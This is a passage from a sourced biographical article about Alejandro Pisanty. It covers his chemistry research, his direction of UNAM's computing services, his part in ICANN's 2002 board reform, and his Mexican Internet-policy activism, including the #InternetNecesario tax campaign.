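# Alejandro Pisanty: UNAM chemist, computing director and Internet-governance figure

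## From chemistry to running UNAM's computing services

Alejandro Pisanty Baruch is a Mexican chemist and a professor in the Faculty of Chemistry of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), the largest university in Latin America. He directed the university's central computing services for about nine years, in two separate terms. Outside UNAM, he worked on Internet governance, serving on the board of ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's names and addresses, and chairing the Mexican chapter of the Internet Society. In a short ICANN biography, his academic fields are listed as Internet governance, cybersecurity, distance education and national digital strategies, while chemistry appears only as the subject of his degrees and his faculty.

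Computers on the Internet find each other by numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as unam.mx into those addresses, and the non-profit Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system worldwide. The Internet Society (ISOC), an international non-profit, promotes an open Internet, common technical standards and wider access, partly through national chapters. Both organisations favour multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical experts, civil society and governments all help make the rules, over rule-making by governments alone.

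The fullest account of Pisanty's career is his own résumé, which ICANN hosts under the title *Dr. Alejandro Pisanty Baruch*. Readers can check much of the university part against UNAM's directories and annual reports, and in a few places the résumé is wrong or too generous to him.

### The chemistry

Pisanty earned a bachelor's in chemistry, a master's in physical chemistry (1982) and a doctorate in theoretical chemistry (1984), all at UNAM. From 1984 to 1986 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart. UNAM's official record of his academic work, the *Reporte individual* (2025), lists 50 years of service, which means he joined the university's staff in the mid-1970s, well before his doctorate.

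That record has nine journal articles, and the early ones are mostly about electrons in metals. An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. When many atoms form a crystal, these energy levels spread into bands separated by gaps, and the way electrons fill the bands determines properties such as whether the solid conducts. Pisanty's first listed paper (1979), with Jaime Keller Torres and others, used a cluster method, in which a small group of atoms stands in for the whole crystal, to calculate how many electron states the noble metals have at each energy. The group then compared the result with photoemission spectra, which record the energies of electrons that light knocks out of a metal. A 1989 paper was about compounds of hydrogen with vanadium, niobium and tantalum. In 1990 he published the band structures of two nickel-platinum alloys with Carlos Amador, whose doctoral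 thesis on nickel and platinum he had examined.

He also wrote for teachers. His 1991 article in the *Journal of Chemical Education* used graphite to introduce chemists to band theory. By 1995 he had moved from metals to a statistical study of how the structure of certain molecules relates to their ability to block the enzyme phosphoenolpyruvate carboxylase. His two co-authors, Mancera and Gómez, had both written undergraduate theses on enzyme inhibitors two years earlier. His list of publications is short for a career of this length, though it may be incomplete for the early years, and it includes no chemistry research after this study.

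He took up administrative posts in the faculty soon after Stuttgart. He headed the Department of Physics and Theoretical Chemistry from 1987 to 1990, where by his own account he merged undergraduate and graduate work into one department and renewed the laboratories. He then headed the Graduate Studies Division from 1993 to 1995. He never stopped teaching chemistry. UNAM has 52 undergraduate courses on file for him between 2008 and 2024, all but one in Fundamentals of Spectroscopy or Science and Society.

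### The way into computing

Band structures are calculated on computers, which probably explains how a theoretical chemist came to run a computing service. The Internet Society's biography, *Alejandro Pisanty*, dates his involvement with computing to 1972 and with networks to the late 1980s. His publications are consistent with this. In 1996 he and J. K. Labanowski published a case study of electronic mailing lists in chemical research, and in 2018 he co-wrote a history of one such list, the Computational Chemistry List.

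In 1991, Pisanty became technical secretary of UNAM's Computing Advisory Council. The university had created the council in 1985 and turned it into a forum on its computing problems in 1989, according to a later order by UNAM (2025). UNAM's *Dirección General de Servicios de Cómputo Académico* (2004), the computing unit's chapter of that year's annual report, describes the council as the channel for the university's computing budget and the place where it settled policy on equipment, software, networks and security. Pisanty says he served there from 1991 to 2008. The Internet Governance Forum's *Pisanty, Alejandro*, a biography from the UN's annual Internet policy meeting, lists him as technical secretary only until 1997, so he may have stayed on as an ordinary member.

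His résumé lists the growth of UNAM's stock of computers from 2,500 to 58,000 under the council, not under his later directorship. The upper figure is about right, since UNAM reported a census of 56,534 machines in the 2007 edition of the same chapter, with 50,477 of them on the university network. The figures for the years in between are less certain. For 2000, UNAM claimed more than 35,000 computers, while Romo Zamudio (2018) gives 25,000 in *El cómputo y las telecomunicaciones en la UNAM del siglo XXI*, a history from inside the computing unit. Romo Zamudio attributes the growth of those years to the Web, multimedia on compact disc and easier operating systems, which made a wired desktop machine the normal way to work. The council distributed the money, but much of this growth would have happened at any large university.

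From 1995 to 1997 Pisanty coordinated UNAM's Distance Education Project. The task was to get the computing staff, the open university and the centre for educational research to offer courses together, online and by television. EDUNAM, a group he set up there, wrote guidelines for distance education.

### When he was director

He went on to direct the Directorate General of Academic Computing Services (DGSCA, by its Spanish initials). According to his résumé, he was there from 1997 to 2000 and again from 2002 to 2008, and coordinated the open university and distance education in 2001-2002. The Internet Hall of Fame, which inducted him in 2021, instead describes him in *Alejandro Pisanty* as coordinator of UNAM's "Distance Education Program" from 1991 to 2007, and credits him with expanding the university's networks in that post.

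UNAM's records support the two terms. The university dated his appointment to the later one to January 2002 in every annual report from 2004 to 2007. The end of that term is also firm, since UNAM's *Dirección General de Servicios de Cómputo Académico* (2008) lists his successor, Ignacio Ania Briseño, in office from February 2008. Between the terms, UNAM's *Directorio Universitario* (2000) and UNAM's *Directorio Universitario* (2001) both list Víctor Guerra Ortiz as head of DGSCA and place Pisanty at the open university. A list of past coordinators, UNAM's *Directorio de autoridades y funcionarios*, also places Pisanty there in 2000-2001 and a successor from 2002. The résumé therefore dates that post a year late.

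The 1997 start is plausible but harder to confirm, since it rests on Pisanty's word. Another man coordinated the open university from 1997 to 1999, and UNAM's *Dirección General de Cómputo y de Tecnologías de Información y Comunicación* (2022) dates the legal creation of DGSCA to a rector's order of 6 February 1997, a month after Francisco Barnés de Castro became rector. The unit must have existed before the order, because Guerra signs as director general of DGSCA in UNAM's *Testimonios 89 96* (2023), a volume on the years 1989 to 1996. Barnés left in November 1999, during a student strike, and Guerra was back at DGSCA during 2000. The change of director probably followed the change of rector, though the directory for 2000 gives no month.

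The Hall of Fame seems to have combined several jobs into one. The starting year it gives, 1991, is when Pisanty joined the advisory council, and he coordinated distance education only in 1995-1997 and 2000-2001. The difference affects who gets credit, because Guerra was responsible for the university's computing for most or all of 2000 and in 2001.

### What the unit did

According to Pisanty's résumé, DGSCA had more than 1,200 people and a budget of about 30 million dollars a year. It served a university of 300,000 students. It ran the network, central computers and telephones, and also taught computing to the public. In 2007, UNAM counted 21,270 participants in 2,398 courses and replaced 36 telephone exchanges that served more than 13,800 extensions. The campus wireless network, which opened in May 2006, had 22,832 registered users by the end of 2007.

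The best-documented work from the earlier term is SEPAcómputo, a television series that taught computing to people who might have no computer in front of them. Romo Zamudio recounts that DGSCA joined with the university's television service and a Latin American institute for educational media to make it during the strike, which paralysed most of UNAM from mid-1999 to February 2000. DGSCA's staff kept working throughout, though they sometimes had difficulty reaching their own building. The series taught techniques rather than particular products. It was intended for schoolteachers, but pensioners, housewives and schoolchildren wrote in from as far away as Buenos Aires. By 2004 it had 320 programmes in 17 courses. Pisanty writes that he led the series from its inception, which is consistent with the dates.

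The supercomputer KanBalam was the most conspicuous project of 2002 to 2008. UNAM presented it on 16 January 2007 as the most powerful in Mexico and Latin America. In its 2006 specifications, UNAM listed 1,368 processors, counting each core of the machine's 684 dual-core chips separately, and a theoretical speed of 7.113 trillion arithmetic operations a second. KanBalam passed 5 trillion in tests, which ranked it 126th among the world's 500 fastest machines. Its predecessor, bought only in 2003, managed 80 billion operations a second, so the theoretical gain was nearly ninetyfold. By the end of the first year, about 200 accounts from 31 parts of the university had used KanBalam for 90 research projects, in fields from simulated earthquakes to the electronic structure of materials, Pisanty's former subject. Pisanty writes in his résumé only that he "purchased and put in service" the machine,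 which fairly describes a director's part in such a project.

Ixtli, the virtual-reality room, opened in March 2004. It was an auditorium in which a class could stand inside a three-dimensional model of, for example, a molecule or an archaeological site. UNAM put out a call for teaching projects and funded 27 in the first round. The room was in use for 958 hours in 2005, according to UNAM's *Dirección General de Servicios de Cómputo Académico* (2005), but for only 613 in 2006 and 526 in 2007. Attendance fell from 8,741 to 6,591 over the same years. University classes took up only 132 of the hours in 2007. Nearly 30,000 people had visited by then, but many came for presentations, so Pisanty's claim of "a strong impact in education and research" seems somewhat overstated.

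UNAM-CERT is the university's computer emergency response team, which deals with break-ins, viruses and fraud on its network. The security work predates Pisanty's second term, as UNAM celebrated the team's tenth year in 2004. FIRST, the international forum of such teams, recognized it in 2000, and UNAM reported this in a year when Guerra was director. The team grew under Pisanty. It handled 90 incidents in 2000, 4,660 in 2004 and 15,303 in 2006. Part of that rise reflects better detection, since by 2006 the team was running decoy machines and traffic sensors that detected infected computers automatically. It also dealt with 1,100 phishing reports that year, usually within two hours. The Internet Society credits Pisanty with "fostering the growth" of the team, which fits the evidence better than saying he founded it.

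DGSCA also wrote an online voting system for elections to the university's governing bodies. UNAM first used it in 2004. That October, the system handled 62 elections at once, and 9,621 of the 32,358 eligible academics voted. The commission in charge said this turnout, about 30 per cent, was above the university's average.

### Grade records without paper

At the end of each semester, UNAM professors sign an official record of their students' grades. On paper, the signature identifies the signer, and the archived sheet shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. Electronic records need another way to do both, which a public key infrastructure provides.

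Each signer has two keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret, but anyone may have the public key. To sign a record, a program computes a digest of it, a short string that changes if even a single grade changes. The program then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. At the receiving office, a second program uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the record. If it does, someone with the private key signed the record and nobody has altered it since.

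The office still has to confirm whose public key it has. It does this with a certificate, a small file that pairs a name with a public key and carries the signature of a certification authority the office already trusts. Before the certification authority issues a certificate, a registration authority checks the applicant's identity. If a private key is lost or stolen, the certification authority puts the matching certificate on a revocation list, and programs that check the list reject that certificate.

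UNAM built this system in 2005. By UNAM's account, DGSCA acquired software to issue the certificates, set up servers for the two kinds of authority, and wrote its own signing and authentication programs. Staff in the faculties' school-services offices trained as certifying agents. A professor applied for a certificate, an agent validated the application, and the system generated the certificate once the application was accepted. The professor could then sign grade records online in the school administration's information system. A separate identity system kept a single register of the university's members and their permissions.

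The trial began in four places, including Pisanty's own Faculty of Chemistry, with 3,500 certificates. More than 500 professors digitally signed their grade records for the semester that ended in December 2005. A year later, UNAM had issued 15,000 certificates in 27 schools and faculties, and about 80,000 signatures covered 1.1 million grades, close to 70 per cent of enrolment. In the second semester of 2007, more than 21,000 teachers in 33 units used the system, and the university had used the signature for a purely administrative purpose for the first time. UNAM could now receive, move and audit these records without paper. It expected fewer forgeries and, eventually, no need for costly warehouses of old documents.

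The Internet Hall of Fame writes that Pisanty "created the first public key infrastructure" for digital signatures, but does not specify whether it was the first at UNAM or in Mexico. UNAM, however, describes a joint project led by DGSCA, which Pisanty headed. The school administration, the general counsel's office and two other departments took part, and the certificates came from acquired software. UNAM's account does not identify Pisanty as the designer.

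### CUDI and the prizes

Pisanty also helped found CUDI, the University Corporation for Internet Development. This consortium runs a high-capacity research and education network, often called Internet 2, that links Mexican universities to each other and to similar networks abroad. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, Pisanty promoted the idea in 1997 and brought universities, companies and government together behind it. He says he became founding chair in 1999, which is consistent with the earlier date if the campaign preceded the organisation. By about 2007 he had given up the chair but kept a seat on the board, and CUDI had some 170 member institutions, by the Internet Society's count. UNAM won the bids to run CUDI's network operations centre and also operated services for CLARA, the Latin American research network, so Pisanty's university unit did much of the consortium's daily work.

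Pisanty's résumé lists several prizes from 2005 to 2007. The Organization of American States gave the INELAM prize for inter-American informatics in 2005, and Mexico's information-technology industry association recognized Ixtli in 2006. In 2007 the Mexican Association for Continuing and Distance Education awarded its national prize, and *InfoWorld* magazine ranked Pisanty among the top 15 of its 100 chief information officers in Mexico. He also lists the digital-signature project as placing second in the public-sector category of *InformationWeek*'s Mexican awards for 2006, but UNAM dates that award to 2007 and names the university as the winner.

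## The ICANN board and the reform of 2002

Pisanty joined ICANN's board in October 1999, when the organisation was about a year old and still had an interim board of nine. The permanent board was to have nine directors from ICANN's supporting organisations, in which companies and technical bodies work out policy, and nine to represent ordinary Internet users. ICANN announced the supporting organisations' directors on 28 October, according to a notice from the Address Supporting Organization, which had chosen three of them. The Domain Name Supporting Organization chose Pisanty, Amadeu Abril i Abril of Spain and Jonathan Cohen of Canada.

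Pisanty was already among the founders of ICANN's constituency for non-commercial domain name holders, according to the Internet Society's biography. The E-Commerce Times reported that the three winning board candidates had beaten two Americans, a former congressman and a departing executive of Network Solutions, the company that ran .com. Farber (1999), in *ICANN nominates 3 non-US board members to counter bias*, forwarded a news item about a survey in which all three were unpopular with the Internet industry.

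ICANN's *Biographical Data on New Directors*, last modified on 27 October 1999, lists Pisanty as director of UNAM's computing services at that date. This evidence for his first term there is much older than the résumé.

### User elections and Lynn's paper

Among the first matters before the new board was a set of agreements under which Network Solutions would recognise ICANN's authority over the domain name system and receive six dollars for each .com, .net and .org name. By early 2002 ICANN also had a uniform procedure for disputes over names, competition among the companies that sold them, and seven new top-level domains (the endings of Internet addresses). Some of this predated Pisanty's selection, since ICANN had already accredited 70 sellers by then.

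ICANN's board had nine "at-large" seats to represent users. In July 2000 the board changed the bylaws so that users could elect five of these directors online, one from each region of the world. Karl Auerbach won the seat for the United States and Canada, and Andy Mueller-Maguhn won the seat for Europe. Four members of the interim board stayed on in the other at-large seats.

In February 2002, M. Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president for about a year, argued in ICANN's *President's Report* that this arrangement and much else had failed. "On its present course, ICANN cannot accomplish its assigned mission," he wrote. He complained mainly that organisations ICANN depended on were not taking part. Most of the 243 registries for country domains such as .mx had no agreement with it, and neither did most operators of the 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of the domain name system. ICANN therefore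 had no practical means of holding them to common rules.

Lynn also thought ICANN spent too much effort on procedure and had too little money. It was short by 400,000 to 500,000 dollars a year because most country registries paid less than their share. He estimated that full funding would require three to five times the existing budget.

Lynn's remedy was to give governments a role in choosing the board. They would nominate five of its 15 trustees, five would come from a nominating committee, and five, including the president, would sit by virtue of their office. The government nominees could not themselves be officials with policy-making duties. There would be no more user elections, which Lynn called "fatally flawed". He argued that nobody could verify who the voters were and that a small organised group could capture the result. He thought governments had a better claim to represent the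 public than a few thousand people who had signed themselves up.

Lynn linked the elections to ICANN's other troubles fairly indirectly. He argued that three years of debate about elections had used up time and money that ICANN needed elsewhere. The users' election of five directors was not the reason country registries refused agreements.

### The vote in Accra

At its meeting in Accra on 14 March 2002, the board resolved that ICANN should have a strong mechanism for user participation, built on existing local organisations, but said it was "not persuaded" that global elections were the best means. According to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002*, 14 directors voted for the resolutions, Auerbach voted against, and Mueller-Maguhn and Sang-Hyon Kyong abstained.

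Shortly before the vote, Pisanty warned against "seeking democracy without participation" and argued that elections are dangerous when the electorate is poorly defined and poorly informed. He also wanted a clear definition of ICANN's mission. He objected to holding elections before users had organised themselves, a narrower objection than Lynn's view that the idea was flawed from the start.

The opponents proposed two amendments to protect the user seats. Mueller-Maguhn's amendment, which would have added to the reform plan a way of electing or selecting successors to the at-large directors, was defeated by 12 votes to 5. Kyong proposed a commitment to extend those directors' terms if the reform was late, which was defeated by 13 to 3. Cohen thought the terms were very unlikely to run out with no replacements.

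### The committee and its consultations

At the same meeting, the board assigned the Evolution and Reform Committee, chaired by Pisanty, to design the reform. In the résumé that ICANN hosts, he dates his chairmanship from 2000 to 2003, and the Internet Society gives the same years for the committee's work. The starting year is wrong, because the board created the committee on 15 November 2001, as the Committee on Restructuring, and renamed it in Accra, according to ICANN's archived committee page. The end year is plausible, since the committee's public comment forum stayed open until August 2003.

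The other members were Lyman Chapin, Hans Kraaijenbrink, Nii Quaynor and Phil Davidson, who soon resigned from the board. ICANN's *Evolution and Reform Committee* (2002), the text of the Accra resolutions, gave them until 31 May to recommend a mission, a structure and a timetable. It also required them to work closely with Lynn, whose proposals they were judging.

Pisanty (2002) described the committee's first weeks in *Interim Report of the Committee on ICANN Evolution and Reform*. The committee monitored public forums, took comments by e-mail, consulted the officers of ICANN's governmental committee, and planned calls with the domain-name and intellectual-property groups. It also planned to meet in Amsterdam in early April, but Pisanty and Quaynor could not travel and Davidson had just resigned. Chapin and Kraaijenbrink therefore went through Lynn's paper with Joe Sims, a lawyer who attended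 on behalf of Lynn and the senior staff, while Pisanty took part by e-mail.

Pisanty complained that usable proposals were scarce. He added that many private messages were "far more supportive" of Lynn than some of the public forums suggested. Outsiders could not check this, because the committee did not routinely post what people sent to its direct address.

The public record shows plenty of opposition to the reform. In May 2002, the general assembly of the Domain Name Supporting Organization voted 148 to 54 for a request about the reform to the US Department of Commerce, ICANN's contractual partner in the US government, according to NANOG's *Vote on Two motions about ICANN Reform May 2002* (2002). Only 218 of the 586 people on the voting roster took part. Some advocacy groups wanted ICANN's role put up for competitive auction, according to the Center for Effective Government's *No ICANN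 Fix It*.

### The Blueprint

On 31 May the committee published its recommendations, which accepted some of Lynn's ideas but rejected seats for governments, as Mondaq's *ICANN committee refines governance reform proposal* noted at the time. After further comments, it revised the plan and posted *A Blueprint for Reform* (2002) on 20 June, eight days before the board was to vote.

The Blueprint had a board of 15 voting directors, and the bylaws later kept these numbers:

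| Who chose the voting directors | Early 2002 | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users, by online election | 5 | 0 |
| Interim board members still in office | 4 | 0 |
| Supporting organisations | 9 | 6 |
| Nominating committee | 0 | 8 |
| President, by virtue of office | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 15 |

The design centred on a nominating committee of 18 delegates and a chair whom the board appointed. Fourteen delegates would each come from a different group, such as registries, large businesses, small businesses, universities, consumer organisations and individual holders of domain names. The other four would be unaffiliated people who could speak for the public interest. If a group had no organisation yet, the board would at first appoint its delegate. The delegates would choose eight directors for their ability and range of experience, and could not join the board themselves until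 a year after they left the committee.

Each of three supporting organisations would choose two directors and make policy recommendations in its own field. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) took over policy on domains such as .com, and its council gave equal votes to the businesses that provide names and the groups that use them. A new organisation would deal with country domains. The reform left the Address Supporting Organization unchanged and abolished the supporting organisation for technical protocols.

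Pisanty's committee changed Lynn's plan in several ways. Governments got a non-voting liaison on the board instead of five trustees. Lynn had wanted the board to confirm the nominating committee's choices, but Pisanty's committee dropped that power. Core funding would come from a fee of about 25 cents on each domain name, with no contribution from governments. But the committee reached the same result as Lynn on user elections.

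### From Bucharest to the new bylaws

In Bucharest on 28 June, Pisanty moved that the board adopt the Blueprint. All 17 directors present voted for it, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 28 June 2002*. *Government Technology* reported 18 votes, but Auerbach was absent and the minutes are the better source.

Mueller-Maguhn proposed three changes to the accompanying instructions, and the board accepted all of them in some form. One required the nominating committee to represent a balance of the whole "Internet community" rather than the "ICANN community", as the draft had said. Pisanty was the only director to abstain on that change. The board also told the reform committee to consider an At-Large Advisory Committee for individual users, which the Blueprint lacked. By September the reform committee had added it to the plan.

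The committee posted draft bylaws on 2 October, and the board met in Shanghai on 31 October to vote on them. Robert Blokzijl, founder of the European address registry RIPE, thought the vote premature because the address registries, the country registries and the main technical bodies were still dissatisfied. "There are too many holes," he said of the bylaws, as CRN's *Internet Regulatory Body Adopts Governance Changes* reported. His objection was serious because getting such organisations to take part was the first problem on Lynn's list. Lynn replied that much work remained but the bylaws were a step forward. The board passed them by 15 votes to 3, with Auerbach, Blokzijl and Mueller-Maguhn against, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 31 October 2002*.

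The elected directors were a minority but had some effect. Mueller-Maguhn persuaded the board to add the "flow of information" to ICANN's core values and to list on its website how much each financial contributor gave. Both changes are in ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2002), which took effect on 15 December.

The terms of all nine at-large directors were due to end that day. Under the new bylaws they could instead join a Transition Board, which would serve until enough directors had been chosen in the new way. Eight of them, including Auerbach, accepted, according to ICANN's *At-Large Directors Electing to Serve on the Transition Board* (2002). By July 2003 the new board was in office, and the users' directors had no elected successors.

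The At-Large Advisory Committee replaced the elections. It advised the board on the interests of individual users, sent a non-voting liaison to board meetings and chose five delegates to the nominating committee. Those delegates gave it some influence over who became a director, but it could not appoint one itself.

### The dispute over user elections

The reform ended the ability of users in each region to elect a director and replace that director at the next election. *ICANN approves new bylaws that eschew public elections* (Chiu, 2002), a message from an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, presented this change as the main news of the Shanghai vote.

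In Accra, Auerbach argued that ICANN was a policy organisation, not a technical one, and that a board that replaced "one person, one vote" with some test of qualifications was entering very difficult territory. He also objected in his *Diary* (2002) that the board had not posted the Accra resolutions for the public and that directors had received most of them only a few hours ahead. In June he published a rival design, *A Plan To Reform ICANN* (2002), which borrowed the idea of building a system from cleanly separated modules from software engineering.

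The committee agreed with part of this. In the Blueprint it rejected the view that ICANN was merely a technical operator. For example, whoever runs a new top-level domain has exclusive control of it, so someone has to decide on what terms and for how long. But the committee did not think this meant the public should vote. It argued that all directors, however chosen, had a legal duty to act in the public interest, and that a nominating committee of very different people would tend to pick directors who were not tied to any one interest. The nominating committee would also choose more directors than the supporting organisations did. User groups might choose delegates to it in other ways once they were better organised.

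This reply explains how ICANN could find capable directors but does much less to explain how users could remove a bad one, the power they had lost. The committee wrote that it had weighed the arguments for and against different ways of selecting directors, but the Blueprint has no detailed case against elections. That case is in Lynn's paper and the Accra resolutions, where the board called the electorate "easily captureable" and "largely unverifiable".

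The worry about the electorate was reasonable, since there was no worldwide register of Internet users to check voters against. The elected directors were also divided. Quaynor, Ivan Moura Campos and Masanobu Katoh, whom users in Africa, Latin America and Asia had elected, voted with the majority in both Accra and Shanghai. Katoh called the first election an important starting point but thought ICANN could select directors by other means and return to the question in several years.

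A study committee led by a former Swedish prime minister spent most of 2001 on the at-large question and sought a middle course, an electoral process with fewer of these problems. The board thanked the committee but did not adopt its proposal. On balance, the board had good reasons to be cautious about a worldwide vote, but weaker ones for leaving users without a seat of their own.

David Johnson, David Post and Susan Crawford, all writers on Internet law, were more concerned with ICANN's power to make rules. In *A Commentary on the ICANN "Blueprint" for Evolution and Reform*, they pointed out that ICANN's contracts let it impose policies on registries and registrars only where there was a documented consensus. They considered this requirement central to ICANN's legitimacy. Under the Blueprint, the board could reject a consensus policy by a two-thirds vote after sending it back once, and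 could act on its own judgement where no consensus was possible. The committee argued that ICANN could not let a deadlock stop it from acting.

ICANN later restored some of the influence users had lost. Since 2010 the At-Large community has chosen one voting director, bringing the board to the 16 voting members that ICANN lists. User organisations make the choice, without an open vote of individuals. Since 2016 the At-Large Advisory Committee has also been one of five bodies that can act together to remove directors.

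### Vice-chairman

On the day the new bylaws took effect, the Transition Board elected Pisanty vice-chairman by acclamation, with the Internet pioneer Vint Cerf as chairman, according to ICANN's *Organizational Meeting of the Transition Board Minutes 15 December 2002*. The bylaws now provided for annual elections to both offices, which Linda Wilson had proposed in Shanghai. The board re-elected Pisanty in July 2003 and December 2004, according to ICANN's *Election of Board Vice-Chairman* (2003) and *Election of Board Vice-Chairman* (2004), and again under a 2005 ICANN resolution. These dates are consistent with his résumé, which gives 2002-2006.

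He also chaired the board's governance committee, from 2002 to 2007 by his own account, and the Internet Society describes him as the committee's first chair. The same committee recommended him for re-election as vice-chairman in 2004 and 2005.

Pisanty probably left the board in 2007, though sources disagree. His résumé gives that year, and an Internet Society biography written while he still directed DGSCA gives June 2007. ICANNWiki, a reference site about ICANN, lists his second term as ending in 2006, which may instead be when his vice-chairmanship ended.

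### Later work for ICANN

Pisanty later chaired ICANN's first review team on the security, stability and resiliency of the domain name system, from 2010 to 2012. A 2009 agreement with the US Department of Commerce required ICANN to undergo such reviews regularly. By Pisanty's account, the team had 17 experts, who elected him chair.

The team made 28 recommendations in June 2012. It wanted ICANN to publish a single clear statement of its security role and the limits of that role, which recalls Pisanty's demand in Accra for a defined mission. It also recommended a formal framework for managing risks to the system, better enforcement of ICANN's contracts, and budgets that showed its security spending. Finally, the team asked ICANN to help people who discovered threats to disclose them responsibly.

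In 2013 and 2014 Pisanty sat on a strategy panel on ICANN's role among the organisations that deal with the Internet, while governments were still arguing over who should oversee ICANN. Cerf chaired the panel, and Pisanty was in the group that drafted its report. By 2016 he was taking part in ICANN through its user organisations. In a statement of interests that September, he listed himself under the At-Large organisation for Latin America and the Caribbean, as a former director and independent expert.

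## Internet policy in Mexico and at the United Nations

Pisanty chaired the Internet Society's Mexican chapter from 1998, the year before he joined ICANN's board, until 2017. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, the chapter was short of resources in the late 1990s and some of its key people were in conflict. The Hall of Fame credits Pisanty with forming alliances and bringing the group together.

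The Hall of Fame also writes that the chapter influenced telecommunications policy and three successive Mexican governments' digital agendas, their plans for spreading and using information technology. It names no programme that the chapter changed, so the claim is hard to check. In the résumé that ICANN hosts, Pisanty mentions studies for e-Mexico, a project of the federal communications ministry, but he lists them among his own advisory jobs during a sabbatical from UNAM. He also helped run a group of banks, law enforcement and technical experts that worked together against phishing. In 2013 and 2015 he helped organise the Dialogues on Internet Governance, Mexico's equivalent of the UN's annual forum.

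In April 2014, Mexico's Senate was considering a new law on telecommunications and broadcasting. Sociedad Internet de México (2014), the Internet Society's Mexican chapter, sent a working paper on the Internet parts of the bill to Javier Lozano Alarcón, chairman of the Senate's communications committee. The chapter presented the paper as the combined opinions of some of its members, so it does not necessarily represent the whole chapter.

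Pisanty was also a trustee of the worldwide Internet Society. He dates the start of his term to 2007 in one part of his résumé and to 2008 in another, and gives no end date. Either way, he probably joined this board soon after leaving ICANN's.

### #InternetNecesario

Mexico has a special tax on products and services such as alcohol, tobacco and gambling. On 10 September 2009 the federal government proposed extending it to telecommunications at 4 per cent, according to the *Análisis Técnico Preliminar* (2009) by the staff of the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados. Public telephones and fixed lines in small rural communities would be exempt, but Internet access would not. The deputies lowered the rate to 3 per cent and passed the bill on 20 October.

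The finance secretary, Agustín Carstens, argued that the richest 20 per cent of households accounted for half of all telecommunications spending. He thought the exemptions would protect the poor. Opponents replied that this treated the Internet as a luxury, as Global Voices' *Mexico* (2009) reported that week. About 30 million Mexicans, roughly a quarter of the population, were online. A 2006 industry survey had placed more than 40 per cent of users in the two lowest socioeconomic groups.

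In *Chapters and Social Media*, a message sent three weeks later to a mailing list for the Internet Society's chapters, Pisanty (2009) described how the protest began. He wrote that on 19 October he tweeted a link to a short article on his blog, which explained how the tax contradicted the government's own programmes. He said a member of ISOC Mexico retweeted it with the hashtag #InternetNecesario, "the Internet is necessary", and that by that night the phrase was among Twitter's trending topics. The idea had a precedent in Internet Prioritaria, a Venezuelan campaign from earlier that year, and Pisanty later wrote a book chapter on the two movements.

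Global Voices reported an estimate of 35,000 tweets from more than 7,000 people by 22 October. Pisanty's figure of almost 110,000 tweets and retweets for the whole campaign is plausible, since the protest continued for more than a week after that date. The organisers also sought newspaper coverage. In a park, 140 people each held up a placard with one character to spell out a tweet of the maximum length Twitter then allowed.

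The bill reached the Senate on 22 October, and some of the campaigners spoke there the same day. Francisco Javier Castellón, who chaired the science and technology committee, hosted them. He was already a leading opponent of the tax and had been the only senator on Twitter, according to NDN's *Internet Necesario and the Mexican Netroots* (2010).

Pisanty spoke about Twitter's role in the protest and the range of people who supported it. Alberto Serdán complained that the deputies had not analysed why the Internet should be taxed at all. Francisco Alanís, a blogger known as Sopitas, said that 15 or 20 pesos a month meant little to many people but several days' work to others. León Felipe Sánchez, a lawyer, proposed alternatives, such as widening the base of taxpayers. If the tax passed anyway, he wanted the government to spend the money on public infrastructure, such as free municipal networks.

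On 30 October the Senate exempted Internet access, fixed or mobile, and kept the 3 per cent tax on other telecommunications. NDN incorrectly reported that the senators had unanimously voted the tax down. The Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis Técnico Preliminar* (2009) of the Senate's version sets out the exemption's limits. Many households bought Internet access in a package with telephone and television. For these packages, the exemption applied only if the company showed the Internet charge separately on the bill, at the price it would have charged for Internet access alone. The exempt part could not exceed 30 per cent of the package price. On a package of 1,000 pesos, the company could exempt at most 300 pesos, which reduced the tax from 30 pesos to 21.

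Erik Huesca, another campaigner, called the result a partial victory because, he said, companies did not bother to make the deduction, so customers with packages still paid the tax on their Internet service. Pisanty also described the result as a partial repeal.

The exemption has lasted, and it cost the government more as people moved from taxed telephone calls to untaxed data. In *El IEPS a Telecomunicaciones y el Efecto de la Reforma* (2018), the lower house's centre for public finance studies (CEFP) expected the telecommunications tax to raise about 6.5 billion pesos that year. It put the revenue lost through exemptions at 5.4 billion, 89 per cent of it from Internet services.

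The same study gives some support to Carstens, since the richest fifth of the population paid just over half of the tax in 2016. The media scholar Raúl Trejo Delarbre had similarly objected that #InternetNecesario was a conservative movement fighting for privileges. He thought its organisers had confused the tax with problems that did not depend on it, such as the quality of broadband. He seems right about quality, but the better-off accounted for most of the spending partly because fewer poor people were connected, and a tax on access would hardly have helped more of them get connected.

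The deputies passed the tax with no exemption for the Internet, and the Senate added one ten days later, after meeting the campaigners. The timing suggests that the protest was a large part of the reason for the change, although the industry's Mexican Internet Association also opposed the tax and Castellón needed no persuading. In *Empowering People Using Twitter*, Sandoval-Almazan and Gutierrez-Alonso use the case to argue that Twitter lets citizens force politicians and broadcasters to take a position. The meetings in the Senate probably mattered at least as much as the number of tweets. Pisanty seems to agree. In *Keeping the Internet open in Mexico*, his slides for a 2012 talk, he listed "Backchannel important as ever" among his lessons, along with good timing and a positive message.

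The University of California, San Diego, where Pisanty was a visiting fellow in 2010, wrote in its profile of him that he "led" the campaign. The Hall of Fame calls him a co-leader, which is fairer. Andrés Lajous and Óscar Salazar, who had run a project to monitor the elections that July, built the campaign's website with their team, and at least seven other people spoke alongside Pisanty in the Senate.

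### The anti-counterfeiting treaty

Many of the same people then opposed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which a group of governments had been negotiating since 2008. The treaty was meant to strengthen enforcement of trademarks and copyright, including online. An optional clause let a country's authorities order an Internet provider to identify a subscriber whom a copyright owner accused of infringement. Opponents feared that this would lead to the monitoring of ordinary users.

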